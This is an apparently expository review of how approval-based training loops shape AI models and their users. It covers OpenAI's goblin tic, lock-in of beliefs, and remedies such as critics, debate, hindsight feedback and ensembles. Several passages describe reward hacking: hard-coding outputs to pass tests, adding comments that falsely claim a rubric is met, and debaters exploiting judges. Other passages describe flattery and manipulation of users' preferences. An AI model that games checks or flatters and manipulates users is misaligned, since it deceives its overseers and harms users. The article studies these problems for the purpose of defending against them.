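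Disagreement among honest people can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which each pick follows one of two preferences, chosen at random. If the preferences favour clearly different outputs, and outputs that neither favours keep becoming rarer, the model retains both favoured kinds. When the preferences barely overlap, each kind's share of outputs approaches the share of picks made under its preference, so a 40–60 split among users produces roughly a 40–60 split in outputs. If the preferences are similar, the model may settle on a single compromise.

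The experiments on CIFAR-10 were less favourable to minorities than the theory. After training on one preference, the model produced the equivalent of about one class of picture. With two equally weighted preferences, it produced the equivalent of three equally common classes, and with five, 5.4. But when one preference accounted for only 30% of the picks, the model again produced almost a single class, whereas the theory for well-separated preferences predicts that the minority would keep about 30% of the outputs. Training is less exact than the theory assumes, and a small group's favourites can apparently disappear in the process.

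Preserving variety can also preserve errors. In the bookkeeping example, suppose careful evaluators, who approve only 20% of convincing errors, select 10% of the training answers, and the original evaluators select the rest. The model's answers settle at 60% correct and 40% convincing errors, because each group keeps reintroducing what it approves. The convincing errors disappear only if careful evaluators select at least one in seven of the training answers.

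### Models that train on one another's outputs

A model may also learn from text and pictures that other models produced. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train on a mixture of real data, each other's outputs and outputs that people picked. With enough real data in each round, the pair settles into a stable state. More human curation can then make a model worse by its own users' standards, which can't happen when a model optimises for its users' preferences in isolation.

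Suppose one model writes captions and another draws pictures from them, and the caption writer also learns from the pictures. People's picks improve the captions by one point but also remove three points of detail. The pictures lose the same detail, and when the caption writer learns from them, its captions get half a point worse for each point of detail lost. The total effect is 1 − (3 × 0.5) = −0.5, even though each pick was an improvement on its own.

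Zhang and colleagues give a more elaborate caption-and-picture example with the same result. But with their numbers, the models would swing further and further from the stable state as they were repeatedly retrained. Their simulation of a different pair is better evidence. More curation of the first model improved both when they influenced each other weakly, but improved the first and made the second worse when the influence was strong. The team also reports that more curation did not reliably help in experiments with image generators and small language models.

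Real data limits this damage too. Compared with training on real data alone, training on a mix of real and synthetic data changes how well either model serves its users by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest public account of a habit that spread through a model's own outputs. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

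With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and the creatures appeared most often for users who had chosen "Nerdy". That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. Its instructions were to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor, which explains some of the whimsy but doesn't mention goblins.

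OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but under strong training even a small advantage can be enough to reinforce a habit.

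This reward was for a style. The account doesn't link it to users' clicks or specify whether people or an AI model supplied the scores, and the users on record were complaining. The case therefore shows how a rewarded habit can spread, but it isn't evidence that thumbs-up ratings produced one.

The company applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without them. If goblins became three times as common in Nerdy answers, for example, they also became about three times as common in other answers, from a much lower starting point. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a change made under one set of instructions will appear only under those instructions.

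Reusing model outputs in training was a second way for the habit to persist. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers contain the tic, the model produces the tic more often, and the company uses some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

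OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed how often it brought up goblins.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, pigeons or "other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. For future training, the company removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of the data.

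A program can search millions of answers for "goblin", but it can't search for missing invoices in the same way. Filtering out individual words may also leave the playful style behind them intact, and the model could then start overusing another word.

### Were the goblins locked in?

The first test of lock-in is whether a trait outlasts its reward. The rise in GPT-5.5 doesn't clearly meet that test. Although the personality had gone by the time the model launched, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI identified the faulty reward, and the company doesn't make clear whether that reward was still part of its training. The habit may have come from the reward itself, from reused answers or from both. OpenAI reports no experiment that separates these causes, which would have required training one version with the old answers but without the reward, and another with neither.

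The goblin habit does not meet the second test, which is whether training had crowded out the alternatives. OpenAI published increases and shares rather than the percentage of answers that contained a goblin, but the habit it describes was an occasional metaphor. The company also offered a command that removes the Codex instruction against goblins for users who want them back, which implies that the model can write without them when told to.

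The result on the third test, how hard the habit was to reverse, is mixed. OpenAI had rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update in about a day. It retired the Nerdy personality about four months after the first goblin count, and by then the habit was already passing into the next model. Restoring an older version would not have helped much, since several earlier versions had the habit too. Still, the company could suppress the habit with an instruction and knew which reward and words to remove.

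The goblins are therefore a documented case of a habit spreading across models, but only a partial case of lock-in. The evidence for lock-in would be stronger if they returned in models trained entirely after the repair. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 models began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, but the replacement doesn't show whether the habit disappeared with the older model. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers deception and disobeyed restrictions but not verbal habits. GPT-6 Astra would be a good place to look for the habit, because it was trained partly on outputs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

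## How AI output changes the people who approve it

The calculations so far have mostly kept evaluators' beliefs and tastes fixed while the model changed. In real use, people also learn from the answers they read. A bookkeeper who regularly asks a chatbot about tax may come to believe what it tells her and then judge its later answers by that belief. If she has learned an error, filtering the chatbot's old outputs out of the training data wouldn't remove it, because her ratings would still favor answers that repeat it.

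### When an initial error fades

Suppose that small businesses should set aside 25% of their profit for tax. Their owners know this, but a chatbot says 15%. In each round, the developer retrains the chatbot on the owners' verdicts, which moves its answer a fraction m of the way towards their estimate. Meanwhile, the owners move a fraction u of the way towards the chatbot's answer:

new answer = answer + m × (estimate − answer)
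new estimate = estimate + u × (answer − estimate)

If m is 0.3 and u is 0.1, the gap shrinks by 40% every round. The quantity u × answer + m × estimate never changes, so the two meet at

(u × first answer + m × first estimate) ÷ (m + u) = 22.5%

Everyone now agrees with the chatbot, and everyone is wrong. Whichever side moves more slowly keeps more of its starting view.

Now suppose the owners also learn from their tax bills, closing a fraction e = 0.05 of the gap between their estimate and the true 25% in each round. Their estimate first falls to about 23%, then recovers along with the chatbot's answer, and the remaining error halves about every 19 rounds. In this sketch, even weak correction from real outcomes eventually removes an initial error.

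It doesn't remove a bias in approval. If owners like to hear a figure one point below their own estimate, because a smaller tax bill is good news, retraining pulls the chatbot towards that lower figure. The owners' lasting error is then

approval bias × u ÷ e

They learn twice as fast from the chatbot as from tax bills, so their error settles at twice the bias.

| Owners learn from tax bills | Approval favours lower figures | Owners settle at | Chatbot settles at |
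|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Yes | No | 25% | 25% |
| Yes | Yes | 23% | 22% |
| No | Yes | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |

The lasting error should therefore be largest where people consult a chatbot often and the world corrects them slowly, as with pensions or diets.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses similar equations for a network of people who also learn from one another. Nobody receives outside evidence after the start, so beliefs settle on a weighted average of the starting ones. The AI has no starting view, but it changes how much each person's counts in that average. If it retrains quickly, it mostly repeats current beliefs, which already give too much weight to a majority whose members listen mainly to each other. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that with very fast retraining, practically no way of weighting the groups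 reliably beats having no AI across the range of networks they consider, but some ways do if retraining is slow enough.

Fast retraining helped in the tax example only because the owners began with the right answer. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that using several specialised AIs, each learning from people who know its topic, improves learning even when the AIs update quickly, because an error in one topic doesn't spread to the others.

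### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which people can end up wrong even though they receive new evidence forever. Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with some random error, and has both an estimate of it and a degree of confidence in that estimate. An AI pools everyone's beliefs and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, but it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

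Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. With N − 1 people and one AI, a unit of confidence in every person adds up to (N − 1) × λ₁ in the AI and comes back to each person as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while confidence from people's own measurements grows only in proportion to the number of measurements. Early errors then outweigh all later measurements, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a false value. If the product is 1 or less, the group converges on the truth. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues simulated the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, and every run converged on a false value.

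In the earlier sketch, tax bills eventually determined the outcome because owners gave them the same share of attention in every round. Here, that share shrinks towards zero as people grow more confident.

The low threshold depends on the AI adding up people's confidence as if each person's evidence were independent. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (N − 1), and the group would lock in only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from users, which they note can move the system away from lock-in.

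They then simulated the process in words, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. It played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, and also an authority that summarised their opinions back to them. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale, and this result held across eight runs. But one model played every part, the instructions told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. People who know different things and have stubborn friends might not converge like this.

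The team looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

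Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The stronger result is that diversity turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model, at all three switches the team could test. Most other influences on what people write about change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend at a switch suggests that the switch caused it.

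That doesn't show which feature of the new version mattered. People may have changed their requests because it wrote differently or was better at certain tasks, even if it had learned nothing from earlier users' beliefs. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of the changes were statistically significant, and the change in the main measure was not one of them. Qiu and colleagues write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

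The measure also records what people mention, not what they believe. Users could all start asking about the same election and still disagree about it, so a fall in diversity is only weak evidence of lock-in and doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

### Learning a bias from an AI

Experiments can isolate the AI's effect on people. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labelled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

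The classifier amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a three-point tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the tilt, but when they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it chose "more sad" every time. If the labels are unrelated to the faces, the best way to predict them is to always give the more common answer.

Another 50 people then did the task with this classifier. On each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the classifier, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with it, the share of "more sad" among their first answers averaged 56.3% and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying it.

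People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. They also changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who disagreed with the classifier. Part of the difference came from the label "AI". When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, participants' "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block.

In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, they overestimated it by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measure the two algorithms had influenced them equally.

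The team also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. Participants were shown photographs of six people and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man in 32% of trials before seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

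These experiments show that people can absorb an AI's bias without noticing, at least for the length of a session. They didn't test whether the loop sustains itself, because Glickman and Sharot never trained a second classifier on the more biased answers. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the effect lasts. Participants had little to correct them, whereas the owners in the tax example eventually get a bill that can reveal a mistake.

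### Whose preferences should count

When a question has a correct answer, we can check a changed belief against it. If the tax rate is 25%, an owner who comes to believe otherwise is wrong. We can't check changes in tastes and values this way. If a chatbot changes what someone wants, that person may sincerely approve of an answer they would once have rejected.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to order fast food. The assistant could hold her to her first request or do what she now wants. It could also soothe her worries about her health until they no longer bother her, and she would then be satisfied with the result.

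Carroll and colleagues compare such choices by replacing the usual single reward function with a set of them, one for each state of mind a person might be in. In their simplest case, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so he gives the first showing minus 100 points. But it turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each later showing. If an AI maximises Bob's ratings over time, its total returns to zero after the second showing and is positive from the third onwards. Bob's later approval is real, although his earlier self would have objected.

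Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to serve.

| Judge the AI by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Their preferences at the end | People whom the AI has won over endorse how it won them over |
| Their preferences at the start | The AI holds people to wishes they may outgrow |
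| The preferences they would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help people develop better ones, and may still push them the wrong way |
| Their preferences at each moment, as long as the AI doesn't change how these develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their reaction to the next response only | The AI ignores delayed harm, such as the distrust that clickbait causes |
| One privileged set of preferences, such as those they would hold on reflection | Somebody has to decide what these are |
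| Every set they might come to hold, so that by none of them is the AI worse than no AI | Where the sets conflict, the AI may have to do nothing |

An AI that serves a person's starting preferences has no incentive to change them, but it may do so as a side effect. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An AI that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write and to keep writing, however miserable he is. The same thing can happen if the AI serves the preferences Derek would have after reflection, if he would still want to be a poet.

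Different parts of the approval loop fit different rows. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation comes from someone the conversation may already have influenced, so it is closest to judging by final preferences. A fixed reward model preserves the preferences people had when they supplied the comparisons. Collecting new comparisons for the next round updates the reward model but doesn't undo earlier influence, so Bob, once he believes conspiracy theories, would vote for more of them.

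Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle the matter. The numbers could be identical if the AI were a tutor introducing Bob to a subject he disliked at first, yet most people would welcome that change. The researchers take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and suggest that an AI might do the same. The comparison is encouraging, but a friend usually isn't collecting ratings from millions of people, as an AI may be.

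### What users approved and what they regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that users were losing their independent judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation for three risks: that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over their personal decisions. In severe cases, Claude affirmed elaborate theories of persecution, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote messages to lovers and relatives that users apparently sent word for word.

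Such cases were rare. Anthropic reported severe risks of three kinds: distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, users handing over moral judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and users handing over decisions in about 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, appearing in around 8% of them. Users usually invited these responses with questions such as "what should I do?" and seldom objected to the answers.

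The team then applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these clicks alone would therefore risk rewarding the behaviour.

Once there were signs that the harm had happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs-up was below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some users who had sent a message Claude drafted came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up stayed above average. Most of these users kept their false beliefs, even when they had ended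 relationships or lost money as a result.

Approval fell partly because the study counted expressions of regret as signs of harm, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so "later" means later in the same chat. They would have missed someone who regretted a message a week afterwards and never told Claude. The contrast with false beliefs is more informative because it suggests that waiting for a later judgment helps only if the person has discovered the mistake by then.

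The ratings also don't prove that users preferred the risky answers to better ones, because users weren't shown an alternative. The people who rate answers are also a small and unusual group. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing among more replies didn't change the share of risky ones much, which suggests that the reward model didn't favor them as users' ratings did, but didn't screen them out either.

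Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The increase is consistent with people and models drawing each other towards dependence, but it could equally reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users growing more comfortable discussing personal problems. People may also send fewer complaints about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, so all other conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings.

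### Complaints, competition and older media

There are good reasons to doubt that people will simply come to like whatever their chatbots do. Users noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. Anderson and colleagues point out that users complained again when ChatGPT became cold, so their tastes had not shifted to match the product. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked a chatbot less when it flattered them more. People can also switch to a rival, which gives developers a commercial reason to fix a model that becomes tiresome.

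In the faces task, participants who worked alone began with a slight bias but lost most of it after the first block, without anyone telling them the right answers. A feedback loop can also spread accuracy. In the dots task, the accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates.

This reply is strong when people can recognise the fault, but weaker when they don't notice the influence, as with the biased algorithm in the dots task or the flattery that Cheng and colleagues' participants took for objectivity. Competition doesn't help people who don't notice flattery either, because they would choose the flattering product.

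A broader objection is that tastes have always changed with the media. Advertising, schools and therapy all change what people want, often on purpose, and few people would call every such change a loss of independence. Research on social media also gives reason for caution. Qiu and colleagues report that studies disagree on whether recommendation algorithms trap people in echo chambers, and that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

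A recommendation algorithm that picks videos can push each viewer in a different direction, whereas a chatbot's developer usually trains one model on everyone's approval and gives it to everyone. Any influence the chatbot has is therefore more likely to push millions of people in the same direction, leaving fewer people around them who hold a different view and could correct them.

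## Methods that tie approval to correctness

A developer can change the approval loop at four points: the evaluator's verdict, the reward computed from the verdicts, the update to the policy, and the decision to release the new model. Some changes add information about correctness that the evaluator lacked, while others only slow the drift towards whatever she approves. For example, a test file with commas in its amounts would reveal the bookkeeper's missing invoices, but a stronger KL penalty would only slow the spread of the line-skipping fix.

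### Critics that point out errors

The most direct remedy is to show evaluators the faults in an output before they judge it. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the training. Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the team trained CriticGPT on the rankings with ordinary RLHF.

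CriticGPT was therefore also trained on human approval, but its reviewers knew where the bug was, so they could tell a critique that caught it from one that only sounded thorough. They agreed less when they ranked critiques of unaltered programs, and the critics trained on those rankings were worse.

Reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that evaluators had rated "flawless".

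The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more false ones. Reviewers who edited its comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims. The method still needs a person who can check whether a reported bug is real, which is easier than finding it unaided.

A more recent paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tests whether a critic can help an AI judge that is weaker than the model it judges. One model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's verdicts were clearly better with the critic than with the first model's argument alone in three of five pairings of models, and about the same in the other two. In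 those three pairings, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic.

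The limit c ÷ (c + h) shows how much such an improvement helps. Suppose a critic raises the share of errors an evaluator catches from 60% to 70%. If the starting model is right half the time, the highest correctness that training on the evaluator's approval can reach rises from 71% to 77%. If the model is right a tenth of the time, the limit rises from 22% to 27%. To reach 90% in the second case, the evaluator would have to catch almost 99% of the errors.

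### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. This gives each debater an incentive to expose the other's false claims that the judge would have missed alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, making three short arguments each. The experiments involved 507 people in total, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a correct general belief about the topic. In the main experiment, debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser who argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

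The gain is real, but people still score only a little above the 50% they would get by guessing. The comparison also somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the people who read debates started from a lower level and had more room to improve. Still, debate also did better in an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where it raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

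Pooling several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted a group's votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped human judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with AI to save money can't assume that debate will still improve accuracy.

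These experiments measured verdicts but didn't train a model on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did. One model solved a problem, another criticised the solution, the first replied, and an AI judge then decided. Carro and colleagues call it the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which such training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A false argument, like a false answer, can win approval if it is persuasive.

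### Verdicts after the consequences

Critics and debates help an evaluator predict whether an answer will turn out well. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show the evaluator the outcome instead. They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation depends on the user's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. If a chatbot falsely tells a shopper who wants an 8K television that a cheap model has 8K resolution, the shopper will be pleased until the television arrives and the claim proves false.

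Waiting for real consequences is slow and could expose people to harm, so the method simulates them:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do.
2. Another model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the user's requirement.
3. The evaluator compares two such episodes, knowing the outcomes, and the developer trains the chatbot on these verdicts.

The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by raising users' expectations. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that a bad product will work well, the chatbot will still learn to recommend it.

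In the main experiment, a simulated shopper chose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product had −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough gave 0.8. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and true utility, whereas training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero.

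The team then had 200 people shop with the help of two versions of a small Llama 3 model.

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most informative, because a developer who collected ratings at the end of each chat would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

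Shopping suits the method because it is easy to check a television against a list of features. Nobody has such a list for the effects of a diet or a pension plan over 20 years, and Liang and colleagues concede that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Some mistakes also don't show up in the outcome. Shoppers who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't regret missing a good product that the chatbot had talked them out of.

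### Tests, proofs and how models game them

Automatic checks add more information about correctness than any other change to the reward, but only about what they cover. Suppose one invoice in 20 has a comma in its amount. A test on 20 random invoices would miss the bookkeeper's fault 36% of the time, and a test on 100 would miss it 0.6% of the time. Training reinforces whatever passes, so the faults that survive tend to be rare.

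A model can also satisfy a test without solving the problem. If it can see that the numbers in the test file should add up to 4,310, it can pass with a program that always prints 4,310. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write in *MONA* that their method for preventing reward hacking would not stop this trick, known as hard-coding. In their experiments, a model that wrote its own tests learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Developers can hide the tests, draw inputs at random and keep a second set of tests out of training. A gap between the scores on the two sets reveals gaming, and Farquhar and colleagues measured it this way.

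A computer-checked proof leaves less room for error, because the checker verifies every step for all inputs. But the statement being proved may not cover everything the program should do. Someone could prove that the repaired invoice program never crashes, for example, even if the fix works by skipping lines.

### Rubrics and feedback in words

For essays or advice, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an AI judge marks one by one. A rubric for the bookkeeper's request might include whether the program reads every amount and whether it reports any line it can't read. The evaluator then benefits from the rubric author's knowledge, because she has to check for faults she might not have thought of. However, experts have to write the rubric, and a model may learn to appear to meet the criteria without meeting them. For example, it could add a comment claiming that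 the program reads every line, and a judge that trusts comments would mark that criterion as met. More detail also doesn't guarantee a better verdict. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* picked the better document less often with checklists than by overall preference.

Another proposal trains the model on the evaluator's words instead of a score. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both be reduced to a score of 0.8. They put the feedback in front of the original request and train the model to reproduce the output that received it. When using the trained model, they put the feedback they want in front of a new request. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat strong score-based methods.

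The mathematics leads back to a familiar rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that the output receives this feedback

This follows the same rule as curation, except that evaluators show approval with praise instead of a click. If they call the line-skipping fix "functionally correct", asking the model for functionally correct programs will produce more fixes like it. Evaluators can help by describing a fault in words, but only if they have noticed it.

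### Groups of reward models

A single reward model may give a huge score to a bad output by accident. Developers can train several reward models, which researchers call an ensemble, and distrust outputs on which they disagree. In the version that *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes, the reward is

average score − w × variance of the scores

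where w sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter version uses the lowest score. The table shows both for three reward models, with w at 0.1.

| Output | Scores | Average | With penalty | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips commas (correct) | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Skips lines | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nonsense that one model likes | 10, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |

The average alone would favour the nonsense. Either correction ranks the nonsense below the line-skipping fix, but neither helps the correct fix, because all three models learned the same preference from the same evaluators.

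Ensembles are a good defence against the heavy-tailed errors that undermine the KL penalty. If three reward models each independently make a huge error on one output in 10,000, all three err together on one in a trillion. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found the method "highly effective" against over-optimisation.

Real reward models aren't independent. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) warns that the models in a group may be too alike, and that a group needs several times as many parameters as a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also points out that groups need more memory and computing time. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces these requirements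 by giving the reward models a shared base and separate final layers. However, models that share most of their parameters seem more likely to share their mistakes.

By contrast, Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement targets a shared bias, but it requires the developer to know when the user is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting of old comparisons makes the reward model better at predicting approval but adds no new information about correctness.

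### Smaller steps

Early stopping, a limit on KL divergence and Meta's ceiling on win rates all reduce how far the policy moves before someone checks it again. They need few resources and work against any fault, including ones nobody has thought of. They also hold back improvement, so a developer who stops training too early loses some correct programs along with the faulty ones.

The reward model's score keeps rising after correctness peaks, so the developer needs a separate measure of correctness, such as a few hundred answers that experts have checked, to decide when to stop. Without one, the developer can only guess how far to trust the reward model.

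### Training for consistent answers

A model that sycophantically agrees with a user's wrong answer will often answer correctly when the user states no preference, so its own neutral answer can serve as the training target. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They record the model's reply to a plain question, then add a cue such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and train the model to give the same reply. A variant trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt, to match those for the plain question.

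The test used multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Training on replies raised how often Gemma 3 27B avoided sycophancy from 67.8% to 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and rose from 86.0% to 89.2%. General knowledge scores changed by about one percentage point for both models. The variant that used activations did about as well on Gemma but barely helped Gemini.

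The replies had to come from the current model. Training Gemini on replies written by the much older GPT-3.5 lowered its resistance to sycophancy to 81.4% and its knowledge score from 90.3% to 66.4%.

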